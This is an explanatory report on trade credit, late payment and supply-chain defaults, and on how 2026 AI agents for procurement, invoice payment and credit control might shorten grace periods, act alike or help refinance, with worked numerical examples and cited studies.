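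Suppliers seem to treat valuable customers more leniently. Ersahin, Giannetti and Huang found in *Trade Credit and the Stability of Supply Chains* that suppliers gave more credit to firms hit by natural disasters, especially where the relationship mattered. The affected firms also gave more credit to customers who would be hard to replace. A wider comparison of Swedish firms in the 2016 Panaxia paper shows that those buying specialised inputs adjusted their trade credit more when cash ran short, but the same test on large US firms showed no such difference.

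The chance of recovery, q, also depends on what the customer's other suppliers do. If five suppliers wait and the sixth demands cash, the customer may fail anyway, and each of the five would have done better to demand payment first. This can happen without any hostility if each supplier expects the others to be strict. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding from the data, but it matters for credit-control agents because they could all become stricter at the same time.

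### When everyone is short at once

Panaxia's clients could rely on their trading partners because those partners were financially healthy. Ersahin and colleagues found that supply chains mostly stayed intact after disasters, and that customers left a firm hit by a disaster only when both the firm and its suppliers were short of finance.

In a general slump, firms have fewer healthy partners to absorb late payments. In the 2016 paper, Amberg and colleagues found that US firms whose cash flow moved with the rest of the economy got less relief from trade credit than firms whose troubles came at other times. Using daily French data on missed payments to suppliers, Bureau, Duquerroy and Vinas found in *Activity Shocks and Corporate Liquidity* (2024) that a firm with a substantially larger net trade-credit position (roughly, what it owes suppliers minus what customers owe it) was 10% more likely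 to default during the first Covid lockdown. Bills for earlier purchases kept falling due after sales had stopped.

Banque de France's *Activity shocks the amplifier effect of trade credit* (2023) adds that in a general slowdown, a firm has to renegotiate with many suppliers, which is harder than renegotiating with one or two banks. In 2019, French firms owed suppliers nearly seven times as much as they owed banks in short-term loans, so most of the renegotiating would have to be with suppliers.

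### Who pays for the waiting

The grace period works as a buffer because a firm that pays two weeks late keeps the money for two weeks of purchases in its account. Boissay and Gropp cite a 2004 survey in which French firms had 52 days to pay on average and took 14 more. The median firm in their sample owed suppliers 21% of its assets. If that sum represents 66 days of purchases, the 14 late days were worth about 4.5% of assets. The median firm's cash and short-term investments came to 5.5% of assets, including the money it kept by paying late. If it had paid on time and nothing else had changed, it would have had only about 1% left.

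But the firm's own customers were late too. They owed it 28% of its assets, and 14 days of that is worth about 6% of assets. Late payment moves cash from one firm to another without creating any. A typical firm loses slightly more from its customers' lateness than it gains from its own, and it gains overall only when it can delay paying its suppliers by more than its customers delay paying it.

In France, large suppliers were owed most of the late payments by value, but the burden was heavier for small firms relative to their size. In quarters when customers missed payments, the missed sum averaged 0.3% of a small firm's assets and 0.1% of a large firm's. Among firms with an unpaid bill, the unpaid sum was less than 1% of cash for the median firm but more than seven times cash for the worst-hit 1%. Credit insurance would seldom have helped, because it usually covers a customer's bankruptcy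 rather than a delay.

These French records mostly show weak firms relying on strong ones. But large buyers also pay late when they have the cash, and Gonzalez estimated that this left small and medium-sized firms in France short of €13 billion. Public bodies pay late too. *Government Arrears and Corporate Policies* uses a programme that unexpectedly paid off overdue local government bills but accidentally left out some similar firms. The firms that were paid built up cash, but those with good access to finance also repaid debt, while those without it repaid their own suppliers and invested more. The government's late payments had therefore been holding back investment by firms without good access to finance and delaying payment to some of their suppliers.

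### Patience or slow paperwork?

None of these studies measures how often suppliers choose to tolerate late payment and how often they just haven't got round to chasing the bill. On the buyers' side, forgotten or ignored bills made up only 2% of the unpaid money in the French register. But forgetting is probably more common with ordinary invoices, because French banks sent buyers regular lists of bills about to fall due, usually every week, and ordinary invoices come with no such reminder. Disputes are harder to interpret, since some must be stalling and others must be about a wrong price or date on the bill. Boissay and Gropp concluded that disputes mostly did not hide a lack of cash, because older, larger and healthier firms disputed bills more often.

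Suppliers' slow response to late payment could reflect either deliberate patience or overworked accounts departments. French suppliers typically sent reminders in the two to three weeks after the due date, and only about 15% charged interest. Taking a customer to court took seven months on average and cost 7.6% of the bill, which gave suppliers a good reason not to sue. The best evidence of deliberate patience is that suppliers gave more time where the relationship was worth more, a pattern that overwork would not produce. Suppliers also kept selling on credit to customers that had missed payments. About 15% of French buyers that missed a payment for lack of cash later did so again with the same supplier, and the share that kept receiving credit was higher, because it also includes buyers that then paid on time.

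Panaxia's clients showed a third kind of tolerance. Their money arrived later and later for more than two years, and although they noticed and complained, only two of them left. The manager who ran the company in its last months gave three reasons why the others stayed: the collections themselves went smoothly, switching carriers was a nuisance, and two of the main owners were banks, which made the company look safe. Panaxia had also told its support staff to blame the delays on technical problems.

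A credit-control agent that sent reminders on the first day and stopped deliveries on the tenth would remove the part of the buffer that comes from slow paperwork, without any manager deciding to give customers less time. It would probably also have detected the delays at Panaxia in 2010, when transfers went from two days to five. The first clients to leave would have escaped the loss, but their departure would have cut off the new takings Panaxia depended on, and the remaining clients would have faced its bankruptcy sooner.

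## Which buying, scheduling and paying decisions do AI agents make in 2026?

On 20 October 2026 the card network Visa and two billing companies, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot in which an AI agent pays real business invoices after an employee of the buying firm approves each one. Companies give agents more freedom in negotiations with small suppliers, where some deals need no human approval. There does not appear to be a well-documented case of a seller's agent setting a credit limit or stopping deliveries to a customer on its own authority.

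### What counts as an AI agent

Much buying and paying was already automatic before AI agents. A warehouse program can order 500 steel tubes whenever stock falls below 200, and accounting software can make a weekly payment run that pays every approved invoice due before the next run. Both follow rules written in advance, so the same figures always give the same result. With an AI agent, a model works out the steps, so identical inputs can lead to different actions.

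Payment companies have used AI for four decades without giving it this role. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), trace the use of AI in payments to an American Express program of the 1980s that applied if-then rules to credit authorisation. Neural networks began scoring payments for fraud in the 1990s. These systems assessed payments that people had started.

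The label on a product is a poor guide. The research firm Forrester, which reviews payables software, warns that many vendors call their products agentic but few offer real autonomy. It is more useful to ask whether a person approves the result before it takes effect. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, use roughly this test. Assisted software drafts and recommends. Semi-autonomous software can accept pre-approved clauses or adjust prices within set limits, while people keep the critical decisions. Fully autonomous software closes the deal without approval, but still inside limits that the company has set. The same test can be applied to each step of an order:

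| Step | Fixed-rule version | Best-documented AI version | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | List of approved suppliers | Keelvar's customers: agents run bidding rounds | Agent, within limits |
| Negotiating terms | Standard contract | Walmart: software agrees terms with small suppliers | Agent, within limits |
| Placing the order | Reorder when stock falls to a set level | SUEZ: agents handle purchase requests | Agent for many requests, staff for the rest |
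| Booking the delivery | Calendar of free slots | No well-documented case | Staff or a fixed rule |
| Checking the invoice | Match against the order and delivery note | BILL: AI reads invoices and flags odd amounts | Buyer's staff |
| Paying | Weekly payment run | Pilot of BILL, Visa and Billtrust | Staff approve, agent pays |
| Setting a credit limit | Fixed ceiling per customer | No well-documented case | Staff or a fixed rule |
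| Sending reminders | Letters at set intervals | Billtrust: agents for receivables work | Unclear from public descriptions |
| Stopping deliveries | Block on overdue accounts | No well-documented case | Staff or a fixed rule |

### From supplier to delivery

The sourcing software company Keelvar describes AI agents that decide when to invite bids from suppliers and run the whole process. Keelvar's *The Two-sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* reports that most of the company's customers now use autonomous sourcing for real purchases. Those customers bought the software for this purpose, so this is weak evidence about other firms. Elsewhere, AI mostly advises. For example, Revilla and Saenz describe how IDEXX Laboratories used AI to find which of its 70-odd global suppliers were vulnerable to sanctions on Russia, so that the company could adjust their contracts.

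The furniture maker next has to agree on a price and a payment date. The best-known agents for this come from Pactum, whose customers include Walmart. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and that about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiating. Hiring enough buyers to negotiate with them would have cost more than it gained. In a pilot, Walmart invited about 100 of these suppliers, 89 took part, and the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of those, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took an average of 11 days and saved Walmart 1.5%. Accounts differ on whether payment terms lengthened to an average of 35 days or, as ProcureCon Supply Chain reports, by an average of 35 days.

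The chatbot in these deals has limited freedom to negotiate. According to an IEEE Spectrum extract in Human Progress' *Contract Negotiation Bots Could Soon Be on Both Sides of the Table*, the language models gather information on prices and past purchases but don't write new clauses. The chatbot then sends the supplier perhaps three sets of terms. If the two sides agree within a target range, the purchase goes ahead. Otherwise, they keep negotiating. One bot can hold 2,000 such negotiations at once.

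Companies differ in how much they let AI decide. Walmart has used AI to agree on restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, according to Revilla and Saenz. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used semi-autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts.

For payment chains, the due date is probably the most important thing these agents negotiate. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Walmart uses Pactum at scale to discuss payment terms as well as discounts. Pactum advertises longer terms as a benefit to buyers. Its *Capture savings* gives a median gain of 30 days where suppliers moved toward the buyer's terms, and calculates that 10 more days on $1 billion of purchases frees about $27 million in cash, which comes from the suppliers. A firm that sells such a buyer $500,000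 a year would be lending it about $41,000 more by giving it 30 extra days. An agent can therefore reduce a supplier's cash buffer even when everyone pays on time. "Small supplier" here means a small account for the buyer, so some of these suppliers may be large firms that can easily afford the longer terms.

Zhang (2026) writes in *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* that AI systems increasingly trigger restocking orders, reserve stock and sometimes authorise payment, but names no company where they do. One of Zhang's examples, a system that reorders when stock drops below a threshold, could also be a fixed rule. The vendor Pactum gives a more concrete example, reporting that SUEZ eliminated 80% of manual reviews of purchase requests and cut review time by 90%. These figures don't separate the model's contribution from what simpler rules would have achieved.

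Zhang also describes a hypothetical case in which an ordering agent causes a payment problem weeks later. During a price spike, the agent buys slightly above the usual price but within its programmed tolerance. The invoice is 12% higher than expected. The supplier insists that the order was valid, and the buyer's procurement team disputes it. In the French register, disputes were the main reason that buyers missed due dates, so ordering agents could affect payment even where people still make every payment.

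Delivery scheduling has the least public evidence of AI agents making decisions. The closest examples involve buying transport, not booking delivery times. Revilla and Saenz report that Maersk used AI negotiation to secure freight quotes automatically when it had no quotes, and Walmart extended its chatbot to transport rates. Many warehouses already let hauliers book a slot in an online calendar, which needs no AI.

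### Checking and paying the invoice

Once the tube arrives, the furniture maker checks the invoice. Traditional software compares it with the order and the delivery note and sends any mismatch to a person. Forrester reports that software now reads invoices and enters the data unattended at many organisations. Agents can also match invoices to partial deliveries or service contracts, which fixed rules handle poorly, and suggest how to resolve a missing order number or a tax error. They pass only the ambiguous cases to staff. BILL's product does less on its own. BILL says its AI reads and codes invoices and flags unusual amounts while the buyer's staff are approving them.

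This step determines which invoices are held up. An agent that resolves a wrong order number in a minute could shorten many of the delays that now look like disputes, but the same agent could lengthen them if it is set to flag every small difference. Forrester's account gives no figures on how payment times changed.

The October pilot covers the payment itself. Many suppliers want customers to pay through the supplier's own website, so even a firm with automated approvals may need an employee to visit several sites to pay. In the pilot, according to Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026), the buyer first approves the invoice and the payment instructions. BILL's agent, which is registered with Visa, then starts the payment using a digital substitute for the buyer's card details. Billtrust, which runs the supplier's portal, recognises the agent and lets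 it pay without a password. Suppliers keep their own rules on which payments to accept.

Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) correctly says these payments need no human authentication, meaning that no person has to log in or confirm the payment. But the agent does not choose which invoices to pay. In its use of judgement, it is closer to an old payment run than to a finance manager, though unlike a payment run it can navigate another company's website. The pilot handles real transactions, but the companies have not disclosed how many, what they are worth or when other firms can join.

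Similar products give agents about the same authority. Visa's *Agentic payments* describes a pilot with the payments company Juspay in which a user can tell an agent to "fetch and pay all approved invoices for this week." The firm sets the rules, and a person has picked both the invoices and the week. PYMNTS's *Visa and Ramp Develop AI Agents for Corporate Bill Pay* reports that Visa and the spending-management company Ramp also announced bill-paying agents in March 2026.

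None of these companies describes an agent that checks the firm's cash and decides to delay a supplier's payment. The models can probably do it. Davidovic and Tourpe cite work by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, in which generative AI kept a cash reserve and put urgent payments first without special training. Companies have other reasons to hold back. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about a single agent that can create supplier records, approve invoices and release money. Firms normally divide those tasks among employees so that no one person can invent a supplier and pay it.

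### The seller's side

The steel firm has to decide how much to lend the furniture maker, when to chase it for payment and when to stop delivering. Ordinary accounting software can already do this by fixed rules, such as blocking an order above the customer's credit limit, sending a reminder after seven days and putting the account on hold after thirty. A credit-control agent would add judgement, such as treating a loyal customer that has had a fire differently from one whose payments have been getting later for months.

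Vendors are building toward this, but their public descriptions are vague. Crowdfund Insider's *Billtrust Announces AI Product Enhancements* (2025) describes a platform with hundreds of specialised agents that work together on sellers' receivables and learn from a large network of buyers and suppliers. PYMNTS's *Billtrust Debuts AI Assistant Connectivity to Promote AR Automation* (2026) describes a later product that connects a seller's receivables data to general AI assistants. With that data, an assistant can help staff decide which overdue customers to call, but neither announcement establishes that an agent is allowed to refuse credit or stop a delivery.

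Payment reminders will most likely be automated first, because an unnecessary one does little harm. BILL already has AI that emails a buyer's suppliers on its own to collect a US tax form, and chasing an invoice is a similar task. Forrester finds that agents have also begun answering suppliers' routine enquiries to payables departments, so software may already be replying when the steel firm asks when it will be paid.

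### The IMF's three layers

Davidovic and Tourpe propose a model that separates an AI agent's judgement from the movement of money. The model is a design principle and does not describe all existing systems. Their note gives their own views, not necessarily the IMF's.

In the intent layer, agents interpret what the user wants, compare options, negotiate and draft a payment instruction. The authorisation layer checks that instruction against fixed rules, such as spending limits, approved recipients, sanctions lists and a digitally signed mandate showing what the agent may do and for whom. If the instruction fails, the system rejects it or sends it back to the agent. The settlement layer, made up of card networks and bank payment systems, carries out the instructions that pass and does not change them. In the October pilot, the supplier's acceptance rules and the check on the agent's identity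 belong to the authorisation layer.

Adaptive judgement should be kept out of authorisation and settlement mainly because a settled payment may be impossible to reverse. Language models can respond differently to the same input and sometimes produce plausible but false statements. That is tolerable in a draft that will be checked, but a payment system needs to give the same answer every time, and the law in most countries requires a payment order to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder. Davidovic and Tourpe add that setting a model to behave more predictably does not solve this, because nobody can guarantee that it will repeat a decision or explain it in terms a court could use. Fraud-detection models may inform the authorisation rules but should not make the decision. Davidovic and Tourpe accept that agents could do limited settlement work, such as matching records, though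 this would reduce legal certainty somewhat.

The model protects well against payments that should not happen, but the harm in a payment chain comes from late or missing payments. An agent that put off every approved invoice by two weeks would do so in the intent layer, so the rules in the authorisation layer would have no payment to reject. The firm would need an additional rule, such as a latest payment date for each invoice. The three layers also don't cover a decision to stop deliveries, because it is not a payment. Davidovic and Tourpe list agents that time their payments alike as a risk, but they are mainly concerned with the strain on banks' payment systems rather than on suppliers' cash.

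### How many firms use them?

There is no good measurement of the share of orders or invoices that AI agents handle. In April 2026, Davidovic and Tourpe described adoption in payments as early and limited, and the October pilot is consistent with that.

Most of the larger numbers come from companies selling the software. Pactum reports that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its system. It also reports that the manufacturer Honeywell has completed more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. Agents may not have agreed all of the $55 billion without approval, but Honeywell's use is well beyond a trial.

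A survey of smaller businesses gives a better idea of demand, though not of use. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) reports that 31% of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses wanted AI from their bank or other financial institution to track bills and expenses, and 21% wanted it to pay them. PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, ran the survey with Velera, which provides payment services to credit unions. Firms that want AI to pay their bills wouldn't necessarily let it choose the payment date.

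Forecasts are higher, partly because they include more kinds of software. Revilla and Saenz cite a prediction by the research firm Gartner that half of all companies will use AI tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027. This includes tools that draft an email for a buyer to edit, so the prediction could come true even if few agents act alone.

### Agents on both sides of one contract

AI agents probably still rarely act on both sides of one contract. In the best-documented negotiations, such as Walmart's, a large company's software deals with a person at a small supplier. Keelvar described supplier-side bidding agents as the endgame for its market, and in the Spectrum extract's headline, bots negotiate for both sides in the near future. Fintech News cites a Forrester prediction that at least one in five business sellers would use their own agents to make counteroffers to buyers'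 agents during 2026, but no published count confirms it.

Among payment examples, the October pilot by Visa, BILL and Billtrust comes closest to having AI agents act for both sides. Visa's German-language announcement, *Visa, BILL und Billtrust starten Praxistest für plattformübergreifende Zahlungen mit vertrauenswürdigen KI-Agenten* (2026), describes agents carrying out transactions for buyers and suppliers. But in the published accounts, the supplier's software verifies the buyer's agent and applies acceptance rules, which takes little or no judgement.

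AI agents can deal with each other. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes an academic contest with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* covers a student-built marketplace with an agent for each company's product. No firm's cash depended on the outcome in either case.

Cascade risk depends most on invoices where the buyer's payables agent can decide when to pay and the seller's credit-control agent can decide when to stop delivering. There is no well-documented example of this. If such agents handled 10% of buyers' payables and 10% of sellers' credit control, and adoption on the two sides were independent, only about 1% of invoices would involve both. The share could be lower at first, because large buyers have tended to use their agents with small suppliers that have none.

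That could change quickly, since small firms don't have to build their own agents. BILL sells to small businesses, and PYMNTS reports that agents from another payments company, Melio, can pay through suppliers' existing billing systems without any new enrolment. The same few platforms may then serve many buyers and sellers, which would make their agents more likely to act alike at the same moment.

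## How could agents on both sides turn a delay into a default?

In the earlier chain, A owes B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes D 80. A has 40 in cash, and B and C have 20 each. This time A's trouble is temporary. It needs its 40 for wages, so it pays nothing on the due date. It can pay the whole 100 thirty days later, but only if it receives B's next delivery, because it needs those parts to finish and sell its goods. The reasoning that follows is based on this invented example, not on measurements.

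On the due date, B pays C the 20 it has. C adds its own 20 and pays D 40. What happens next depends on whether C keeps supplying B:

| Firm | Owes | Pays on the due date | Pays in total if C waits | Pays in total if C stops deliveries on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| B | 90 | 20 | 90 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 |

If C waits, B gets its materials, A gets its parts, and every firm has settled its debts by day 30. If C's credit-control agent instead follows a rule meant to protect C and stops deliveries on day 1, B has nothing to send A. A can then pay only its 40, so B again loses 60 and C loses 30.

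A loan would also solve the problem. If B can borrow 70 on the due date, it pays C in full, C pays D in full, and deliveries continue. B repays the loan when A pays. At 12% a year, thirty days' interest is 0.7.

### The grace period and the time to find cash

A delay becomes a default when the grace period is shorter than the time the debtor needs to find cash. B needs 30 days if it has to wait for A, and less than a day if a bank lends to it at once. This assumes that the debtor needs the deliveries to earn the money, since a customer that could sell a warehouse to raise cash could still pay if supplies stopped.

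Even if C is patient, B has to keep supplying A after a missed payment, and D has to keep supplying C. The chain can therefore wait only as long as its shortest grace period. If each of the three has a 90% chance of waiting thirty days and they decide independently, the chance that all three wait is 73%.

Agents may shorten both the grace period and the time a debtor needs to find cash, so they could make defaults more or less likely. Suppose they cut the grace period from 45 days to 10. If they also cut the time to find cash from 30 days to 5, the debtor still pays in time. If they cut it only to 15 days, the debtor defaults, though it would have paid in time before.

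The grace period is probably easier to shorten, because a firm can cut it to one day by changing a setting. How long it takes to find cash depends on where the cash comes from. A bank could approve a loan in minutes, but making furniture and getting paid for it takes weeks, however good the scheduling software is.

Agents could make defaults more likely by reacting faster to bad news, delaying payments until the last permitted day, acting alike, over-ordering in a shortage and making due dates coincide. They could also make defaults less likely by detecting trouble earlier, paying faster, finding loans sooner and agreeing on new due dates more easily. Nobody has measured which effects are larger.

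### Faster reactions to bad news

Suppliers can withdraw credit before a customer has missed a payment. On 6 September 2017, the press reported that the retailer Toys R Us was considering bankruptcy. According to Licensing International, a trade association, 40% of its more than 3,600 suppliers would ship only for cash on delivery within a week, and all of them within ten days. They had usually given the company 60 days to pay. The trade publication Retail Dive reports that the company suddenly needed more than $1 billion because of the new terms, though analysts had thought it had enough cash to get through the holidays. It filed for bankruptcy on 18 September. Herrick's *Is This The End For Geoffrey the Giraffe?* (2017), a law firm's note to clients, calls the reports a self-fulfilling prophecy.

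The numbers come from the company's own court papers, and its managers had an interest in blaming the suppliers. Toys R Us also had about $5 billion of debt and had lost money three years in a row. The run by suppliers probably affected the timing of the bankruptcy more than its likelihood.

People took ten days to do this, but credit-control agents reading the same headline could do it in an hour. Before it filed, the company arranged a loan of about $3 billion to fund its bankruptcy. If its suppliers had acted faster, it might not have had time to arrange the loan.

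The luxury retailer Saks Global failed much more slowly. After buying Neiman Marcus in December 2024, it could not pay suppliers on time, and some stopped shipping. Saks's borrowing limit depended on its stock, so as its shelves emptied, it could borrow less and fell further behind. Bondoro's *Saks Global*, a summary of the case, reports that goods still sold well where stores had them. Saks raised $600 million in the summer of 2025 but could use only $244 million of it to catch up on suppliers' bills. In January 2026 it filed for bankruptcy, owing Chanel alone $136 million, according to Retail Dive (2026).

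Suppliers gave Saks about a year, but it still failed. An agent that noticed the lengthening delays in early 2025 might have lowered the credit limit a little each month, leaving the supplier with a much smaller unpaid bill. Earlier warning can protect suppliers even if it makes the customer fail sooner. A gradual cut also gives the customer time to find other money. The danger comes when an agent responds to the same warning by stopping all deliveries at once.

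Suppliers also come back when there is money to pay them. Bloomberg's *Saks Global CEO Says Top Brands Are Shipping Despite Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that more than 380 brands, including some that had earlier paused, were shipping to Saks after it secured about $1.75 billion of new financing. A big brand can wait for that, but a small supplier with one main customer may not survive the pause.

Agents could also change which suppliers stay with a struggling customer. Garcia-Appendini and Montoriol-Garriga (2020), in *Trade Credit Use as Firms Approach Default*, found that trade credit shrinks on average as a firm nears bankruptcy, but that suppliers who would find it costly to switch to other customers keep selling and lend more. An earlier version, *Trade credit use as firms approach default* (2014), found that about a third of suppliers left well before the default. If procurement and sales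 agents made it cheaper to find new trading partners, more suppliers would probably leave early. The customer could replace them faster too, but a new supplier is unlikely to offer a struggling new customer 60 days' credit, so the customer would probably lose that financing.

### Holding payment to the last permitted day

If a firm tells its payables agent to preserve cash, the agent will probably pay every bill on the last day the contract allows. Suppliers then lose the few days of slack that early payment used to give them, and any error that delays a payment makes it late.

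Suppliers may also accept payment later than the contract allows. A buyer's agent could learn from past invoices that a supplier tolerates ten days' lateness, and pay on the ninth day every month. That uses up a grace period meant for emergencies. When the buyer has a problem and needs thirty days, it has one day left before deliveries stop. If the supplier's agent responds by tolerating only five days, the buyer's agent would move to the fourth. Each adjustment makes sense for the firm making it, but together they could leave almost no grace period.

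Payment delays leave firms less time to work, even when nobody defaults. In the model in *A Theory of Payments-Chain Crises* (Bigio, 2021), a firm starts some orders only after its customer has been paid by someone else, and each payer inspects part of the work before paying. If that part is a tenth, the second firm in the chain can work for 90% of the period, the third for 81% and the fourth for 73%. Firms consider how paying late hurts them, but not the delays it causes further along the chain.

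Some evidence from real firms supports this. In *Payment-Chain Crises*, Bigio, Méndez and Van Patten (2026) linked Costa Rican firms' bank payments to their electronic invoices and identified firms that pay suppliers only after their own customers pay. When some buyers' funds were unexpectedly frozen, payments slowed and productivity fell. The study did not involve AI agents.

A payables agent could just as well pay early, for example when a discount for prompt payment is worth more than the interest on the cash. Faster payment reduces the sums at risk. If the firms in the chain settled twice as often, A would owe B only 50, B would owe C 45 and C would owe D 40. If A still had 40 and paid it to B, B would have 60 and could pay C in full. But A would have had to find the other 50 sooner, which a firm short of cash can't do. The benefit therefore depends on large buyers with spare cash choosing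 to pay early.

AI models can probably balance saving cash against paying promptly if a firm asks them to. One model did this in the Bank for International Settlements' tests, reported in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*. But those tests covered a bank's payments, not a buyer's choice about when to pay suppliers who depend on the money.

### Ten suppliers and one rule

Suppose a firm has ten suppliers, and each has a 10% chance of withdrawing credit in a given month. On average one will withdraw, whether they decide separately or all follow the same rule. But the chance of a mass withdrawal is very different in the two cases:

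| How the suppliers decide | None withdraws | At least one withdraws | Eight or more withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 35% | 65% | about 4 in 10 million |
| All by one shared rule | 90% | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| By a shared rule in one month out of 20, otherwise independently | 38% | 62% | 1 in 200 |

Even occasional sharing makes a mass withdrawal more than 10,000 times as likely as it is among independent suppliers. The probabilities are invented, but any small chance of withdrawal would produce a wide gap between the rows.

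Whether a shared rule harms the customer depends on what the customer needs from its suppliers. If it can replace any one supplier's credit but not the credit of eight, the shared rule is far more dangerous. If it can't build anything without all ten suppliers' parts, the shared rule is safer, because when suppliers decide independently, at least one leaves in 65% of months. A shared rule also removes the fear that one impatient creditor will hurt the patient ones, because if all ten agents judge that the customer will pay on day 30, all ten wait.

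Much therefore depends on whether the shared judgement is right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that AI traders in a simulated financial market made prices more accurate when they had reliable information, and much less accurate when they all received the same misleading commentary. If ten suppliers' agents all relied on the same mistaken credit report, none of them would provide an independent check on it.

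Using different AI vendors may not be enough to make suppliers act independently. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike, and that sharing a provider made no clear difference. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) reports that in another simulated market, varying the providers did not reduce simultaneous selling, but making the automated rules less alike did. Ten suppliers using ten different models could still all stop deliveries to a customer when its credit score falls below the same number.

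There is also evidence against herding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which AI agents followed their own private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, questions whether a shared algorithm makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere. But that seems less reassuring for trade credit, where a firm can usually survive one refusal but may not survive ten at once.

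Buyers' agents can also act alike. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that if agents time payments or manage cash in similar ways, payments will bunch together. Banks would then need more money on hand during the day, and settlement systems could become congested. Davidovic and Tourpe attribute this risk to similar models pursuing the same objectives, and say it harms payment systems, payment companies that face delays, and users whose payments fail. They see a case for public intervention because no single firm bears all the harm its timing causes. They also note that requiring human approval can delay payments and add to the shortage of cash.

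Suppliers face the same problem when their customers all pay late together. Suppose a supplier has 100 customers, and each one's payments typically vary by 1 from month to month. If the variations are independent, total receipts vary by about 10, because most of the early and late payments offset each other. If each pair of customers has a correlation of 0.1, total receipts vary by about 33, and the supplier needs about three times the cash reserve to be equally safe. *AgentBank* (2026), a proposal for shared cash pools for AI agents, similarly notes that the usual square-root rule sets reserves too low when agents' demands for cash are correlated. In its simulations, pooling still cut idle cash by 52% to 77% compared with a separate wallet for each agent.

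### Ordering too much in a shortage

Shortages can turn ordering decisions into payment problems. Suppose a steel mill can make only 80 tonnes for each customer that needs 100, and fills the same fraction of every order. A furniture maker that receives 80% of what it orders will ask for 125 tonnes next time to get the 100 it needs. If all the customers do the same, the mill can fill only 64% of each order, so they ask for 156 tonnes, and then 195. The mill now has orders for almost twice what its customers need. Such inflated orders are one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from the retailer up to the manufacturer.

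Buyers who order once a month would take three months to raise their orders from 100 to 195 tonnes. Agents that reorder daily could do it in three days. When the mill's output recovers, it can ship 195 tonnes to a firm that needs 100 and bill it for the full amount. The firm may not have the cash, and it will take longer to sell what it makes from the extra steel. If the firm cancels, the mill still owes its own suppliers for the ore and fuel it ordered to make the larger quantity.

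Unsteady orders can also replace unsteady payments, and vice versa. The business school IESE describes a model by Serrano and colleagues in which variations in payment pass up the supply chain. Managers short of money may be tempted to pay more steadily and vary their orders more instead. This can help their direct suppliers but make payments more erratic further up the chain.

Agents could also avoid over-ordering, because they can cancel a duplicate order as quickly as they place it. They would have less reason to inflate orders if they knew how much the supplier could deliver. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated AI agents buying freight. As many as 76% of first-day requests went to a single haulier, and showing the agents each haulier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third. A mill that published its real output might similarly reduce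 over-ordering, though the simulation did not include deliberate over-ordering.

### Due dates that fall together

Agents that negotiate payment terms might settle on the same convenient date, such as the last Friday of the month, especially if they run on the same platform. Sharing a due date increases the damage from a single late payment. In the example, all of A's debt to B and all of B's debt to C fell due on one day, and B was short by 70 at once.

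Now suppose A owes B four weekly payments of 25, and B owes C four of 22.5. If A misses the first payment, B uses its cash of 20 and is short by 2.5. If A keeps missing payments, B's shortfall grows to 25, then 47.5, then 70 in the fourth week. The largest shortfall is the same as before, but B has three more weeks to find a loan, and C gets most of its first payment on time.

An agent can schedule due dates this way as easily as it can bunch them. People rarely do, because four invoices mean four times the paperwork. The extra work is trivial for software, so this may be one of the easiest ways for agents to make a chain safer.

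### Finding a loan before deliveries stop

If B's agent noticed on day 1 that A had not paid, it could send lenders the unpaid invoice, A's payment record and the order for the next delivery. A loan that now takes a bank weeks to approve might take hours. B could also apply for a loan before the due date if A's other suppliers reported delays. Getting credit sooner would make the chain safer even if C's grace period fell to a day or two.

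But refinancing needs a willing lender, and lenders read the same news as suppliers. Herrick reports that when the rumours about Toys R Us spread, many factors (firms that buy unpaid invoices) and credit insurers withdrew their support too. A lender's agent can refuse an application as fast as B's agent can submit it. Quick refinancing is therefore more useful to a firm with a problem of its own than to one in an industry that lenders distrust.

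### Agreeing on a new due date

C's agent may have good reason to stop deliveries on day 1. B still owes C 70, and C can collect 40 by pressing now. Suppose C's next delivery costs 10 to make, and that if A's plan fails, A will have spent its 40 and will pay nothing. If C counts only the money B owes it, C does better by waiting only if A's plan has more than a 71% chance of success. B and C together do better by waiting if the chance is above 50%, because B also gains if A pays in full.

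If the chance is 60%, C should stop deliveries, but B should want C to continue. B can resolve this by offering to pay C 85 on day 30 instead of 70. C can then expect 41 from waiting (60% of 85, minus 10), slightly more than the 40 it would get by pressing, and B can expect 9 instead of nothing. C would need a similar deal with D, which is also waiting for 40.

People make such deals for large debts. For a small invoice, a few hours of two managers' time can cost more than the deal is worth. Walmart similarly found it too expensive to have people negotiate with its smallest suppliers. Agents could make the deal in minutes and make it conditional on B's other suppliers accepting similar terms, so no supplier has to fear being the only one to wait.

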